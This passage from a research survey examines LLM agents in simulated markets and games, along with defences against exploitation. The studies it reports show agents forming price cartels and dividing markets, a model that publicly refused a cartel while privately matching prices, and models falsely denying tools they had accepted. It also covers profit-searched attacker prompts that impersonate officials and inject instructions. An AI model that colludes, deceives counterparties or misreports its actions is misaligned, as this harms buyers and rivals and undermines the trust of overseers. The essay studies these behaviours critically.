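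The second kind of agent also beat slower, conventional pricing algorithms by undercutting them, which is good for buyers. The comparison shows that an inspector who read only the prompt could misjudge the danger to customers. Because the deployments differ in several ways at once, it's unclear which difference matters most.

### Dividing a market

Sellers can also avoid competition by leaving each other's markets. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024), two firms choose how much of two products to make over 50 rounds. In the main version, each firm can make one product for 40 and the other for 50, and each product's price falls as its total output rises. The firms cannot communicate and are prompted to pursue long-run profit.

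In a representative run with GPT-4.1, each firm ended up alone in one market. Buyers' surplus was about 73% of what it would have been under one-round competition. By the published formulas, it would have been 67% if the cheaper producer of each product had acted as a monopolist, so buyers lost about five sixths of the surplus they would have lost under full monopoly.

Lin and colleagues measured buyers' surplus separately from market shares. This was useful because many of the six models they tested divided the markets, but only a few also cut output enough to hurt buyers.

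The GPT-4.1 firms never returned to the markets they had left, which Lin and colleagues interpret as fear of retaliation. The payoffs make this plausible. A firm alone in its market can earn 1,800 a round. Making 20 units of its rival's product would add 200 at first, but each firm would earn only about 1,444 if full competition followed.

But a simpler explanation is the prompt's advice that making none of a product may be justified, "especially when marginal costs are high". A model that follows this advice leaves the market where its costs are higher, whatever it expects its rival to do. The firms still divided the markets when the costs were 49 and 50. Such a small difference explains the division less well, though the general advice about making none still applied. In another run, a Claude 3.7 Sonnet firm considered returning to a market it had left, because its rival had cut production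 there.

### Whether parallel high prices show agreement

High prices can persist between sellers that have no concept of an agreement. Before testing language models, Bichler and colleagues paired seven conventional learning algorithms in the market with identical products. One of them, UCB, picks the price with the highest average profit so far, plus a bonus that is larger for prices it has tried less often. It learns only from its own profits, yet two copies kept prices 93% of the way from cost to the price ceiling. Most of the other pairs ended near the competitive price.

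The researchers avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. Fish and colleagues use "algorithmic collusion" more broadly, for high prices that learning algorithms reach without people designing them to. Buyers pay the same price whether or not sellers agreed on it, but an agreement would be easier to prohibit than a habit of pricing high.

To look for the reasoning behind the prices, Fish and colleagues split the agents' written plans into 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. They then reset finished runs to an early period, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars and deleted its other notes. The agent set substantially higher prices than in the original run. Text about undercutting had the opposite effect, so deleting the notes cannot explain both results.

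This is good evidence that worry about price wars can raise prices. But the agents rarely wrote about this worry, so the evidence doesn't show that it accounts for most of the markup. The agents also tended to cut their prices after a rival's cut and raise them after a rival's rise, and the effect faded over several periods. Fish and colleagues consider this consistent with reward and punishment, but an agent that simply follows the market price would do much the same.

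An agent might keep its price high only to avoid retaliation, or because it copies the going price. To distinguish these, an experimenter could reset the market and tell the agent that its rival's price can no longer change. The agent should then undercut the rival only if it had been avoiding retaliation.

### Cartels formed by message

When agents can message each other, their messages may show an agreement directly. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* is a forum post about a simulated auction with a chat channel. Three buyers and three sellers, all language model agents, trade over eight rounds. Their prompts include the instruction to "maximize cumulative profit across the whole trading session". The prompts also cover how to send messages and let agents stay silent, but they include no suggested use for the messages.

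Each trade clears halfway between the buyer's bid and the seller's asking price. A seller that raises its asking price from 50 to 70 therefore gets 10 more if it is still matched with the same bid, but it risks losing the trade to a seller that asks less. Agents from all 13 models used the chat to reduce that risk, for example by proposing minimum prices or taking turns to win the best bid.

Another model, o3, read the logs and scored each agent's conduct from 0 to 10 for illegality. The share of games with a score of at least 7 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. These scores are rough evidence because they are a model's judgments of conversations, not legal findings or measures of prices, and o3 was also one of the models in the auction. The goal may not have been the only pressure on the agents. The prompt also described each one as "solely" an execution algorithm and assigned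 risk checks to another system, which could have discouraged them from considering the law.

Some of the high scores also went to a seller and a buyer that agreed on a price. In one game, Claude Opus 4 repeatedly arranged to ask 40 while a buyer bid 64, so they traded at 52. Markets normally allow a buyer and a seller to agree on a price, though in a sealed-bid auction this can shut out rival sellers.

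A better-known cartel formed in Vending-Bench, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs. A model gets \$500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine, and is told to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance. That instruction is stronger than an ordinary profit goal, though the model still isn't told to fix prices. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other.

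Accounts differ on the cartel that Claude Opus 4.6 formed there. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a deal with one rival on the price of bottled water, while Claude World, a secondary summary, reports that the model recruited all three competitors. Customers also lost money in ways unrelated to the cartel. TechRadar reports that the model promised a refund for an expired chocolate bar and never paid it.

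Later models with the same kind of goal behaved differently from one another. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less often than its predecessors. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in an Arena contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to form cartels, a gap this wide would occur by chance about one time in ten.

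Fable 5 sometimes acknowledged that the conduct was wrong. According to NeuronFeed's summary of the results, it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then pursued it as "market stabilization". In another case, it publicly refused to join a cartel while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. An observer who read only its messages would have seen a refusal, even though its prices would have been indistinguishable from a cartel's.

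Cartel members can also harm each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in a July 2026 contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. TechFeed gives final balances of about \$7,400 for Sol, \$7,000 for Claude Opus 5 and \$3,200 for Kimi K3. Breaking the deal hurt Sol's partners and probably helped customers, but a single contest can't show that this is why Sol came first.

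### Advantages described as unfair

In the market studies, the prompts do not tell the agents that high prices harm anyone. Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, told agents about the harm and let them choose whether to collude, but used games rather than markets. Four agents played either Liar's Bar, a bluffing card game, or Cleanup, in which players collect apples that stop growing if nobody cleans the river.

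The researchers offered an agent a tool to share with one partner of its choice. The tool was either a private message channel or a source of strategic hints for the pair. The offer described it as secret and unfair to the other players. The agent could refuse without penalty, and the tool worked only if the partner also accepted.

Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time, while Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every offer. Zeng and Rudzicz examined 40 explanations from GPT-4.1 and 40 from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both sets frequently mentioned the unfairness, but GPT-4.1's gave the strategic benefit as the reason for accepting, and Claude's gave fairness as the reason for refusing. Overlooking the harm was evidently not why GPT-4.1 accepted.

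The table shows how acceptance changed for four of the models. Each cell gives the percentage acceptance rate for the channel, then for the hints.

| Offer | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-72B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Described as secret and unfair | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Same, with no instruction to maximise points | 100, 14 | 68, 24 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Explicit unfairness label removed | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 0, 86 | 0, 0 |
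| Neutral description of a private, exclusive tool | 100, 100 | 100, 100 | 58, 90 | 100, 49 |
| Ethical concerns raised | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Removing the instruction to maximise survival and points made GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 refuse many more offers, so part of their willingness to accept came from that instruction. Removing it made no difference to the eight open-weight models. Raising ethical concerns reduced acceptance to at most 16% in all the larger models, but three of the four smallest still accepted at least 55% of the time.

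Both of the models that had refused the tool accepted it when it was described neutrally. They seem to have refused largely because the earlier description called the arrangement unfair, although an agent could have inferred that from only two of the four players having the tool. An owner or attacker who wants agents to collude has no reason to call the arrangement unfair. Zeng and Rudzicz count refusal as the right answer throughout, which is harder to defend under the neutral description, since a private ally may seem like part of a bluffing game.

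Four newer models also accepted the channel every time under the neutral description, but their responses to the unfair offer varied widely. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the channel 6% of the time and the hints 68% of the time, Claude Opus 5 always accepted the channel but never the hints, and Claude Sonnet 5 refused both. When the prompt said that an outside evaluator could inspect the decision, Sol's acceptance of the hints fell to 36% and Opus 5's acceptance of the channel fell to 20%.

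When Zeng and Rudzicz later asked the newer models about tools they had accepted under the neutral description, the models falsely denied accepting them in 72 of 456 reports. Sonnet 5 always did so when the observer could see only its public report. But it also often denied accepting tools that were open to everyone, so it may not have been trying to hide an unfair advantage.

The researchers ran the games with four small models to see how the tools affected the other players. In Liar's Bar, a player normally challenges a suspected bluff. Pairs with the channel challenged far less, and about 74% of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other. Their scores rose from about 10 to 32 points per game. Equality among the four players was 0.60 at the end, compared with 0.74 without a tool. In Cleanup, final equality was 0.67, compared with 0.94 without a tool, as the scores of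 the two players outside the pair largely stopped growing.

The hints in Liar's Bar told the pair not to challenge each other, so their collusion was instructed, even though they had chosen to accept the tool. The agents with the channel worked out their pacts themselves. GPT-4.1 and the other larger models only decided whether to accept and never played the games, so how much harm they would have done is unknown.

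### Losses measured and losses inferred

These studies give much better evidence about what the agents did than about what outsiders lost.

| Study | Who pays | Evidence of their loss |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Buyers | Buyers' surplus compared with one-round competition |
| Zeng and Rudzicz | Other players | Their scores compared with games without the tool |
| Fish and colleagues | Buyers | Inferred from prices and profits |
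| Bichler and colleagues | Buyers | Prices compared with cost and the price ceiling |
| Auction post | Buyers or rival sellers | Inferred from messages that o3 judged illegal |
| Andon Labs | Customers, suppliers and rivals | Inferred from reports of cartels and broken promises |

In the market that Bichler and colleagues built, prices are nearly as good as a direct measure of buyers' losses. Sales there do not appear to fall as the price rises, so every extra unit of profit is money that buyers lose. In most markets, as in the example with prices of 6 and 9, buyers lose more than sellers gain.

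The causes of the results are hardest to identify in the vending and auction simulations. Vending-Bench scores a model by its final balance, which rises with good stock management as well as with gains made at outsiders' expense. In the auction, a Claude Sonnet 4 seller claimed that its cartel had pushed clearing prices from 66 to 83. If those prices are accurate, buyers paid 17 more per trade, but some of the increase may have come from a rise in the buyers' valuations. Replaying each auction with the same valuations and no chat would show how much of it came from the sellers' messages.

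Harm to absent owners has received the least attention. The seller in Yao and colleagues' capacity auction lost money when the bidders held back, but this loss was only a by-product of the design. The auction simulation could show whether a buyer's agent ever overpays at its owner's expense. In one message, a Qwen-3 seller proposed that it ask 70 and the buyer bid 70. That would hurt the buyer's owner if the agent could otherwise have got a lower price.

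*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) tests whether an agent will pay to uncover a danger that threatens another agent. The loss falls on a teammate who is also a player, although the title suggests a principal whose agent neglects its interests. When agents collude on prices, their owners usually gain from the high price but may face legal action over it. Fish and colleagues quote a US Justice Department official who rejects blaming the model as a defence: "'The model did it' is not compliance."

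## Adaptive opponents and tests of defences

In the harbour game, the hostile League started every run with the same prompt. A real opponent can keep what worked in earlier runs, so a test with a fixed hostile prompt may understate the danger. Suppose a tester writes twelve hostile prompts, eleven of which earn the opponent 20 points and one of which earns it 60. The average is only about 23, but an opponent that tries all twelve and remembers the results will use the 60-point prompt from then on.

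In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) built an opponent that learns in this way. They call the method profit-driven red teaming. Red teaming means testing a system by deliberately attacking it.

### How the search works

The target is an agent whose prompt stays fixed. The attacker, which always runs on GPT-5.2, starts with a greedy prompt that describes the game and tells it to maximise its own payoff. A search program writes variants of this prompt, tests each one against the target and ranks them by the attacker's average profit. It keeps the best few, writes variants of those, and repeats. With three variants per prompt, four prompts kept per round and five rounds, a search tries at most 60 variants.

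If $\pi$ is the target and $s(\phi, \pi)$ is the attacker's profit with prompt $\phi$, the program looks for

$$\phi^\star = \arg\max_{\phi}\ \mathbb{E}[s(\phi, \pi)]$$

The profit is the only feedback the program gets. Nobody tells it which messages are lies or which tactics count as attacks.

Wang and colleagues used four games of up to ten turns, in which the agents can also send free messages. In ultimatum bargaining, two players divide 100 points and each has a cost of 30, so an agreement leaves 40 points of profit to share. In bilateral trade, the item costs the seller 40 and is worth 80 to the buyer, so a sale also creates a joint profit of 40. In the public goods game, a project costs 100 and is worth 70 to each of two contributors, so funding it creates the same joint profit. The contributors get their money back if they raise too little. In the first-price auction, two bidders each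 value an item at 30 and submit sealed bids, and the higher bidder wins and pays the amount they bid.

The table gives the range of the attacker's average profit across six target models, with 20 games per condition.

| Game | Plain greedy prompt | After the search | Targets that lost points on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum bargaining | 20.3–22.0 | 39.1–65.0 | 6 of 6 |
| Bilateral trade | 17.9–29.1 | 36.8–60.3 | At least 5 of 6 |
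| Public goods | 14.5–21.0 | 30.0–70.0 | At least 2 of 6 |
| First-price auction | 4.5–14.5 | 16.8–29.2 | Does not apply |

The attacker's profit rose in all 24 combinations of game and target. In the first three games, if the attacker averages more than 40, the target loses on average, although it could have refused and ended with zero. GPT-OSS-120B did worst. In every ultimatum game it accepted 5 of the 100 points, 25 less than its cost, and in every public goods game it paid for the whole project.

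GPT-OSS-120B would have received a perfect score in ultimatum bargaining if it had been scored by agreement rate. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* also concludes from its own tests that reaching an agreement doesn't show that an agent represented its user faithfully.

The attacker profited less from GPT-5.2 than from any other target in that game, averaging 39.1 points, but GPT-5.2 was less safe than this suggests. It averaged −13.1 points, so the two averages add up to 26. If they come from the same 20 games, GPT-5.2 agreed to a deal in 13 and refused in 7. In those 13 deals, the attacker made about 60 points on average and GPT-5.2 lost about 20. The published spread of the attacker's profits fits this split. GPT-5.2 apparently turned down some bad offers and was badly exploited when it accepted others.

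In the auction, the seller also loses, although no player has that role. Against GPT-OSS-120B, the attacker averaged 29.2 points from an item worth 30, so it won nearly every time and paid almost nothing. The seller could have received up to 30 if the two bidders had competed.

### How far the evidence goes

Wang and colleagues tested the winning attacker in 20 new games, so lucky results during the search don't inflate its profit. Those games measure only how much results vary by chance from game to game, and a second search against the same target might find a weaker or stronger attack. The point values also stayed the same throughout, so an attack may depend on them.

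The intervals printed beside each increase in profit are for the attacker's final profit, not for the increase. For GPT-5.2 in ultimatum bargaining, the increase was about 19 points, and a corrected interval would run from roughly 5 to 33 points.

A more important gap is the lack of a comparison with a hostile prompt written by a competent person. The searched prompt is compared only with an ordinary instruction to maximise profit. This shows that searching makes a greedy agent much more dangerous, but a comparison with a handwritten attack would directly measure how far fixed hostile prompts understate the danger.

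### Deception without an instruction to deceive

The starting prompt didn't ask the attacker to deceive anyone. After the search, attackers posed as officials running the test, misdescribed how the game calculated profit and invented penalties for haggling. In some auctions, the attacker suggested that both sides bid modestly and then bid more than it had implied. Other successful attackers used ordinary bargaining, such as low opening offers, urgency or questions about the lowest acceptable price. Some proposed an even split.

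It is less clear whether the attacker chose to deceive on its own. The search rewrites the attacker's prompt, and a rewritten prompt may tell the attacker to impersonate an official. The published examples are the attacker's messages, so they don't show whether it was following such an instruction. Either way, selection for profit was enough to produce deception. Controls on what people write in prompts would miss some of the danger, because an owner could start such a search with an innocent prompt and never read the rewritten one.

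Wang and colleagues conclude that the attackers did not rely mainly on prompt injection, which is text disguised as an instruction to the target. Their own labels make this less certain, because in each of the four games one group of messages is labelled as injection or as hijacking the target's instructions, and messages in several other groups impersonate an authority. They plot the groups without giving counts.

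### Rules learned from past losses

The same games can be used to build a defence. Wang and colleagues collected the games in which a target model had lost points or let the attacker win an auction very cheaply. They gave the transcripts to the target model, which summarised its recurring mistakes as a short list of rules. They then added these rules to the start of its prompt, without changing its weights.

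With the rules, all six models made a profit in ultimatum bargaining against the attacker that had exploited them. Their averages had ranged from −25.0 to −2.4 and now ranged from 1.6 to 9.3. The average across models also became positive in the trade and public goods games, and the attacker no longer won any auction at a very low price. The reported intervals for the ultimatum gains seem too narrow because they leave out variation in the games played before the rules were added, but most of the gains are large enough to hold after a correction.

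The hardened models still did poorly, as the rules recovered less than half of the roughly 18 to 20 points the models had made against the plain greedy prompt, assuming that those games ended in agreement. A simple software check that blocked every deal worth less than the agent's cost could have prevented the losses without any rules. MiniMax-M2.5 averaged 1.6 after hardening, barely more than such a check guarantees. The check would not hurt an honest partner in these games, since no fair deal falls below either side's cost. It would not help in the auction, where the target's mistake is to bid too little.

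The main doubt is whether the rules work against an attacker that has not yet seen them fail and can search again. Wang and colleagues mention "preliminary evidence" that hardened targets withstand newly optimised attackers in most settings, while a minority need more rounds of training. They give no figures for these results, which matter most because the method is meant to deal with attackers that adapt.

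They also report no games between a hardened agent and an honest partner. Rules that warn against deadlines or claims about procedure could make the agent reject a seller who really has another buyer waiting. An attacker might even exploit how the agent learns. The attacker writes half of every transcript, so it could offer bad deals while acting like a polite, cooperative partner and leave the target with a rule against politeness. This is speculation, but a test would be easy to add.

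### Promises and advice in the prompt

Other defences change the situation in which the agents choose. *GT-HarmBench* tried five arrangements in its stories about high-stakes decisions:

- a message in which the other party states what it will do
- a contract that binds the other party
- a contract with penalties for both parties
- a payment for choosing a particular action
- advice from a trusted mediator

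An early version reported that these arrangements raised the share of socially best outcomes by 14 to 18 percentage points. The current version uses a smaller set of 1,535 scenarios and reports gains ranging from 3 points for contracts to 31 for the mediator. Both figures are averages over six models, which reached the best outcome 62% of the time without any arrangement.

The arrangements exist only in the prompt. The researchers add a sentence or two to the story, and nobody enforces a contract or pays any money. Each text also names the action that would lead to a good joint outcome. In the mediator's version, for instance, a respected and independent expert recommends that action. The 31-point gain therefore mainly measures how readily models follow advice from a source that the prompt describes as trustworthy.

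The profit-driven attackers exploited a similar readiness when they posed as officials. Anyone able to write in the mediator's name could steer a cooperative agent towards a bad choice. A version in which the mediator recommends the harmful action would show whether the models evaluate the advice or simply follow it.

In Chicken, messages and contracts did harm even without an adversary, raising the share of games that ended in disastrous clashes from 6% to 26% and 38% respectively. When told that the other side had promised to give way, models often pressed ahead, which is the best response if the promise is real. But each model was playing a copy of itself that had received the same assurance. An enforced contract would have prevented these clashes, because the bound party would have had to give way. A hostile go-between could cause them deliberately by giving each side a false promise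 from the other.

### Contracts and mediators with force

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built such arrangements into the rules of the game, and software carried them out. Six models, each instructed to maximise its own points, played each other in four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game, a trust game about investing and sharing the return, and the traveler's dilemma, in which each player gains by slightly undercutting the other. The scores below are averages over all four games, scaled so that 0 is the result when everyone defects and 1 is the result when everyone cooperates.

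| Arrangement | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.07 |
| Reputation, with the histories of partners' earlier partners | 0.23 |
| Reputation, with partners' own histories | 0.32 |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 0.59 |
| Mediator | 0.70 |
| Contract | 0.80 |

Each agent designs and proposes a contract, then the agents vote and can accept or refuse the winning one. In the study's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. If a contract makes any defector give the other player 2 points, a lone defector ends up with 1 and its partner with 2, so each player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

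This contract would protect a cooperative agent even from a hostile one, because the payment covers the whole loss. In Rehm's fishery, by contrast, a law could fine or exile an agent without compensating anyone. But a hostile agent can refuse to sign the contract, and the players in *CoopEval* were greedy rather than hostile.

A greedy agent can also use a contract to take most of the gain. It could add a term that always transfers 0.9 points from its partner to itself. Both players would still do best by cooperating, but the greedy agent would get 2.9 points and its partner 1.1. The partner might well sign, since it expects only 1 point without a contract.

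Something like this may have happened in the experiment. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. No set of moves in these games gives the players a higher total than full cooperation, so the excess must have come from other players. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.56 and GPT-4o averaged 0.45. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as "overly nice" in some of these games. The averages don't show how much of the difference came from lopsided contracts and how much from defection against a cooperative partner.

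A mediator publishes a plan in advance, and each agent decides whether to let the mediator choose its move. A good plan for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates when both agents delegate and defects on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. An agent that delegates then gets a payoff of 2 if its partner also delegates, and otherwise gets the same payoff as if it had defected itself, so delegating is no worse than defecting, even with a hostile partner.

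A bad plan removes that protection. If the mediator always cooperates for whoever delegates, a partner that stays out can defect and leave the delegating agent with nothing. The agents also proposed the mediators and voted on them. Delegation by both agents was an equilibrium under 80% to 89% of the proposals in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, and the rates were about 22 points lower in the other two games. GPT-4o often failed to delegate when it should have, and it averaged only 0.24 under mediation.

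Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users who gradually switch to models that earn more. The average score under contracts, mediators and repeated play then rose to about 1, largely because the models that played badly became rare. This is encouraging for the population, but it doesn't help an owner whose agent loses points in the meantime.

Contracts also burden honest parties, who need an enforcer that everyone trusts, time to agree on terms, and something they can transfer as payment. The study's matrix games also leave out conversation, which the profit-driven attackers used to do their damage. A next step would be to reward such an attacker for its profit under contracts and see whether it learns to propose lopsided ones. A moderator, which polices messages without choosing anyone's move, could also remove false claims of authority, but it would need to avoid suppressing legitimate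 claims about deadlines or costs.

Binding agreements can also harm outsiders, and Tewolde and colleagues warn about collusion. In the earlier example of two sellers charging 9, a seller could gain almost 200 in one round by undercutting its rival. A contract with a penalty of 200 for undercutting would make this unprofitable and keep the cartel stable.

### Why reputation helped so little

Reputation was the weakest arrangement in *CoopEval*. Players met new partners each round and could see what those partners had done in the previous three rounds. A version that also showed the histories of earlier partners scored lower than the simpler one.

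Models punished bad records without rewarding good ones. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Taken at face value, this means a hostile agent would benefit from changing its name after every deal, even the ones in which it cooperated.

The comparison is flawed, though, because every agent lacks a record in the first round and has one afterwards, so a general decline in cooperation over time would produce the same pattern. Introducing a newcomer in a later round would separate the two explanations. A reputation system can also punish the wrong party, because an agent that defects to protect itself from a known cheat may look like a cheat to its next partner. The fuller histories should have helped prevent this, but the models apparently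 could not use them well.

In repeated negotiations like those in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, agents can judge a partner not only by its record of cooperation and defection but also by comparing what it said with what it later offered.

### Mandates that each side can verify

Rules in a prompt can fail when a message persuades the agent to ignore them. A mandate is a limit that the owner enforces in software, so the agent can't exceed it whatever the other side writes. A ban on selling below 40 would have blocked every loss-making sale in the bilateral trade game.

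Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, analyses what happens when both sides have mandates and can prove that they follow them. The work is theoretical and includes no experiment with language models. The seller's agent promises to leave the buyer a share $\eta$ of the item's value, while the buyer's agent insists on a share $\sigma$. Neither knows the true value, so each uses its own estimate, $m^S$ for the seller and $m^B$ for the buyer. They can trade only if

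$$(1-\eta)\,m^S \le (1-\sigma)\,m^B$$

Suppose both mandates set the buyer's share at 20%. If the seller's agent values the item at 100 and the buyer's agent values it at 90, the seller asks for 80 and the buyer can pay at most 72. The sale fails, even if the item cost the seller only 40. Both agents are honest and use the same fairness rule, so proof that each followed it would not help. Hard limits can therefore prevent honest parties from making a sale that would benefit both when their estimates differ.

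Proof of compliance also doesn't establish that a price is fair. Xie distinguishes evidence of what the owner authorised, which data the agent used, whether the promised program produced the offer, and which transaction later feedback refers to. In a simple benchmark, the coverage rates of the first three multiply, so 90% coverage of each gives only about 73% coverage of the whole claim.

Even perfect evidence cannot prove that the estimate is correct or that 20% was the right share to promise. If both agents value an item at 100 but it turns out to be worth 70 to the buyer, the buyer loses 10 at a price of 80, even though that price satisfies both mandates.

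Some kinds of proof can help the seller charge more. If the seller proves that its data point to a high value, the buyer's agent may raise its own estimate and accept a higher price. Xie shows that sellers may provide more of this evidence than is best for society, because they gain from the higher price while buyers pay it. They may provide too little proof of restraint, because part of the benefit goes to buyers, who save the cost of checking.

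Proof of restraint could make both sides more flexible. In Xie's numerical example, a seller without proof stays free to charge more, and the buyer responds with a strict limit. With proof, the seller commits to restraint and the buyer relaxes its limit. The seller's payoff rises from 0.85 to 1.10, before subtracting the cost of the proof. But by the published figures, this works only if the stricter limit costs the buyer an amount in a narrow range, between about 0.220 and 0.228, and Xie sets that cost at 0.223. The example therefore shows that the effect is possible but gives little reason to think it is common.

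In the repeated version of the model, a seller that asks too much loses future business, so restraint can be profitable even without proof. This no longer holds if the seller cares only about today's profit or can return under a new identity. The loss of future business is also an assumption for software agents. Xie cites a field experiment with human customers, in which people who saw a deep discount on an item they had recently bought for more ordered about 15% less over the next 28 months.

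An agent may have valid authority to agree to a deal and still lack the money or goods to fulfil it. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) describes a system for an airline buying rooms from a hotel. The system keeps separate records of the agreed terms, each side's authority and the resources behind the deal. When the airline's agent accepts an offer, the software reserves the most the airline could owe, and when the hotel confirms, it sets aside the rooms. If the deadline passes, the airline can't release its money until it verifies that the hotel has closed the offer, since a confirmation may still be on its way. This protects each side from commitments the other can't fulfil, but a hostile seller might be able to tie up a cooperative buyer's budget by never closing its offers.

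## A trial with real owners and real goods

In the studies so far, the researchers decided what everything was worth, and nobody lost money on a bad deal. In December 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, had agents trade its employees' belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the trial, which tested how much an agent's bargaining style and its underlying model affect what its owner gets.

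### How the market worked

Sixty-nine employees in San Francisco took part. In an interview of less than ten minutes, Claude asked each of them what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. The answers went into the agent's prompt. Each owner had a budget of \$100, which Anthropic paid out afterwards as a gift card, plus the value of what the agent had sold and minus the value of what it had bought.

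The agents traded on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The software gave them turns in random order, and on each turn an agent could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. Owners could not approve a deal or step in once trading had started.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market at the same time. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each owner had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only the deals made in one of the all-Opus markets counted. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over \$4,000 in total, and the owners later met to exchange the goods.

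The comparison between models therefore comes from markets where no goods changed hands, and nobody lost money by having Haiku. It is still fair, because owners got their models at random. Many also had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, so Anthropic could compare the same person's results under both.

The evidence on bargaining style is weaker. Owners chose their agents' bargaining styles and kept them in all four markets, so any comparison of aggressive and friendly agents also compares different people selling different things. Running the market four times produced more deals, but from the same owners.

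### Aggressive instructions

One owner told the agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Another wanted to seem nice to colleagues and help them take up hobbies. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and judge which owners had asked for aggressive bargaining.

Aggressive sellers received about \$6 more per item sold, but they had also set asking prices about \$26 higher in their interviews. After adjusting for asking prices, the difference was about \$1 and not statistically significant. Aggressive buyers did not pay less.

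The adjustment may remove too much. According to a footnote, it measures how much of the gap between the owner's minimum and asking prices the agent captured. Suppose two people would each accept \$10 for the same lamp. One asks for \$20 and gets \$15, which is half of the gap. The other asks for \$40 and gets \$20, which is a third of the gap, although that seller earned \$5 more. If a high asking price is part of bargaining aggressively, this measure makes a successful tactic look like a failure. If aggressive owners had better things to sell, the difference should be removed. The trial can't separate these explanations, because nobody assigned the asking prices at random. The footnote also gives the result in dollars without explaining how a share of the gap was converted to a dollar amount.

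The footnotes give p-values but no intervals. An approximate 95% interval for an estimate $b$ is

$$b \pm 1.96\,\frac{|b|}{z}$$

where $z$ is the value of the standard normal distribution that corresponds to the two-sided p-value. The table applies this to the main results.

| Comparison | Estimate | p-value | Rough 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive seller: chance that an item sells | +5.2 points | 0.43 | −7.7 to 18.1 |
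| Aggressive seller: adjusted price | +\$0.95 | 0.275 | −\$0.76 to \$2.66 |
| Aggressive buyer: price paid | +\$0.56 | 0.778 | −\$3.33 to \$4.45 |
| Opus seller: chance that an item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 | −0.2 to 13.5 |
| Opus seller: price received | +\$2.68 | 0.030 | \$0.26 to \$5.10 |
| Opus buyer: price paid | −\$2.45 | 0.015 | −\$4.42 to −\$0.48 |

The trial found no effect of aggressive instructions, but it could easily have missed one large enough to matter to an owner. The instructions could have saved buyers as much as \$3.33 per item or cost them as much as \$4.45, and the median price across the four markets was \$12.

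### Stronger and weaker models

An Opus agent earned \$2.68 more than a Haiku agent when selling the same item and paid \$2.45 less when buying it. In one case, the same buyer paid \$65 for a broken folding bike when the seller was Opus and \$38 when it was Haiku. Owners also completed about two more deals with Opus, though a Haiku agent might otherwise have made some of them.

These price estimates cover only items that sold, and Anthropic notes that they may overstate the advantage if Opus was better at finding promising deals. Raw averages can be more misleading. Opus sellers averaged \$24.18 from Haiku buyers and \$18.63 from Opus buyers, a difference of \$5.55. In the regression, which compares sales of the same item, the buyer's model accounts for only \$2.45, so much of the rest probably reflects differences in what was for sale.

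Anthropic concludes that the model mattered much more than the instructions. The trial supports this less firmly than the p-values suggest, because the two effects on price may be the same size even though only the model's is significant. For sellers, the estimated effects differ by \$1.73, with a rough interval from −\$1.2 to \$4.7 if the estimates are independent. For buyers, the difference is about \$3, and its interval also includes zero. The estimated effects on the chance of a sale are nearly equal.

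### What the owners noticed

After trading ended, Anthropic showed the owners what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets and asked them to rank the results. Of the owners who answered, 28 had used Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other. Seventeen of them preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Owners were slightly more satisfied with individual deals made by Opus, but this difference was not statistically significant either.

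This is decent evidence that the disadvantage was not obvious. It doesn't show that owners were indifferent to it, because with 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer the same model for the result to be statistically significant. The loss was also small. Haiku would have cost an owner roughly \$14 over the week, based on the estimated price effects and the average of about 2.7 purchases and 2.7 sales per owner in the market that counted. Someone comparing four lists of second-hand goods could easily care more about which items were on them.

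Owners rated the fairness of each deal from 1, unfair to one party, to 7, unfair to the other, and the average was 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. A four is the fairest possible rating on this scale, although Futurism's *Weird Things Happen When You Give AI Agents Money* treats it as a mediocre mark. But an average near four does not mean that every deal was fair. If 1 meant unfair to the buyer and 7 unfair to the seller, deals in which Opus charged too much would cancel out those in which it paid too little.

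### Why the laboratory results can still hold

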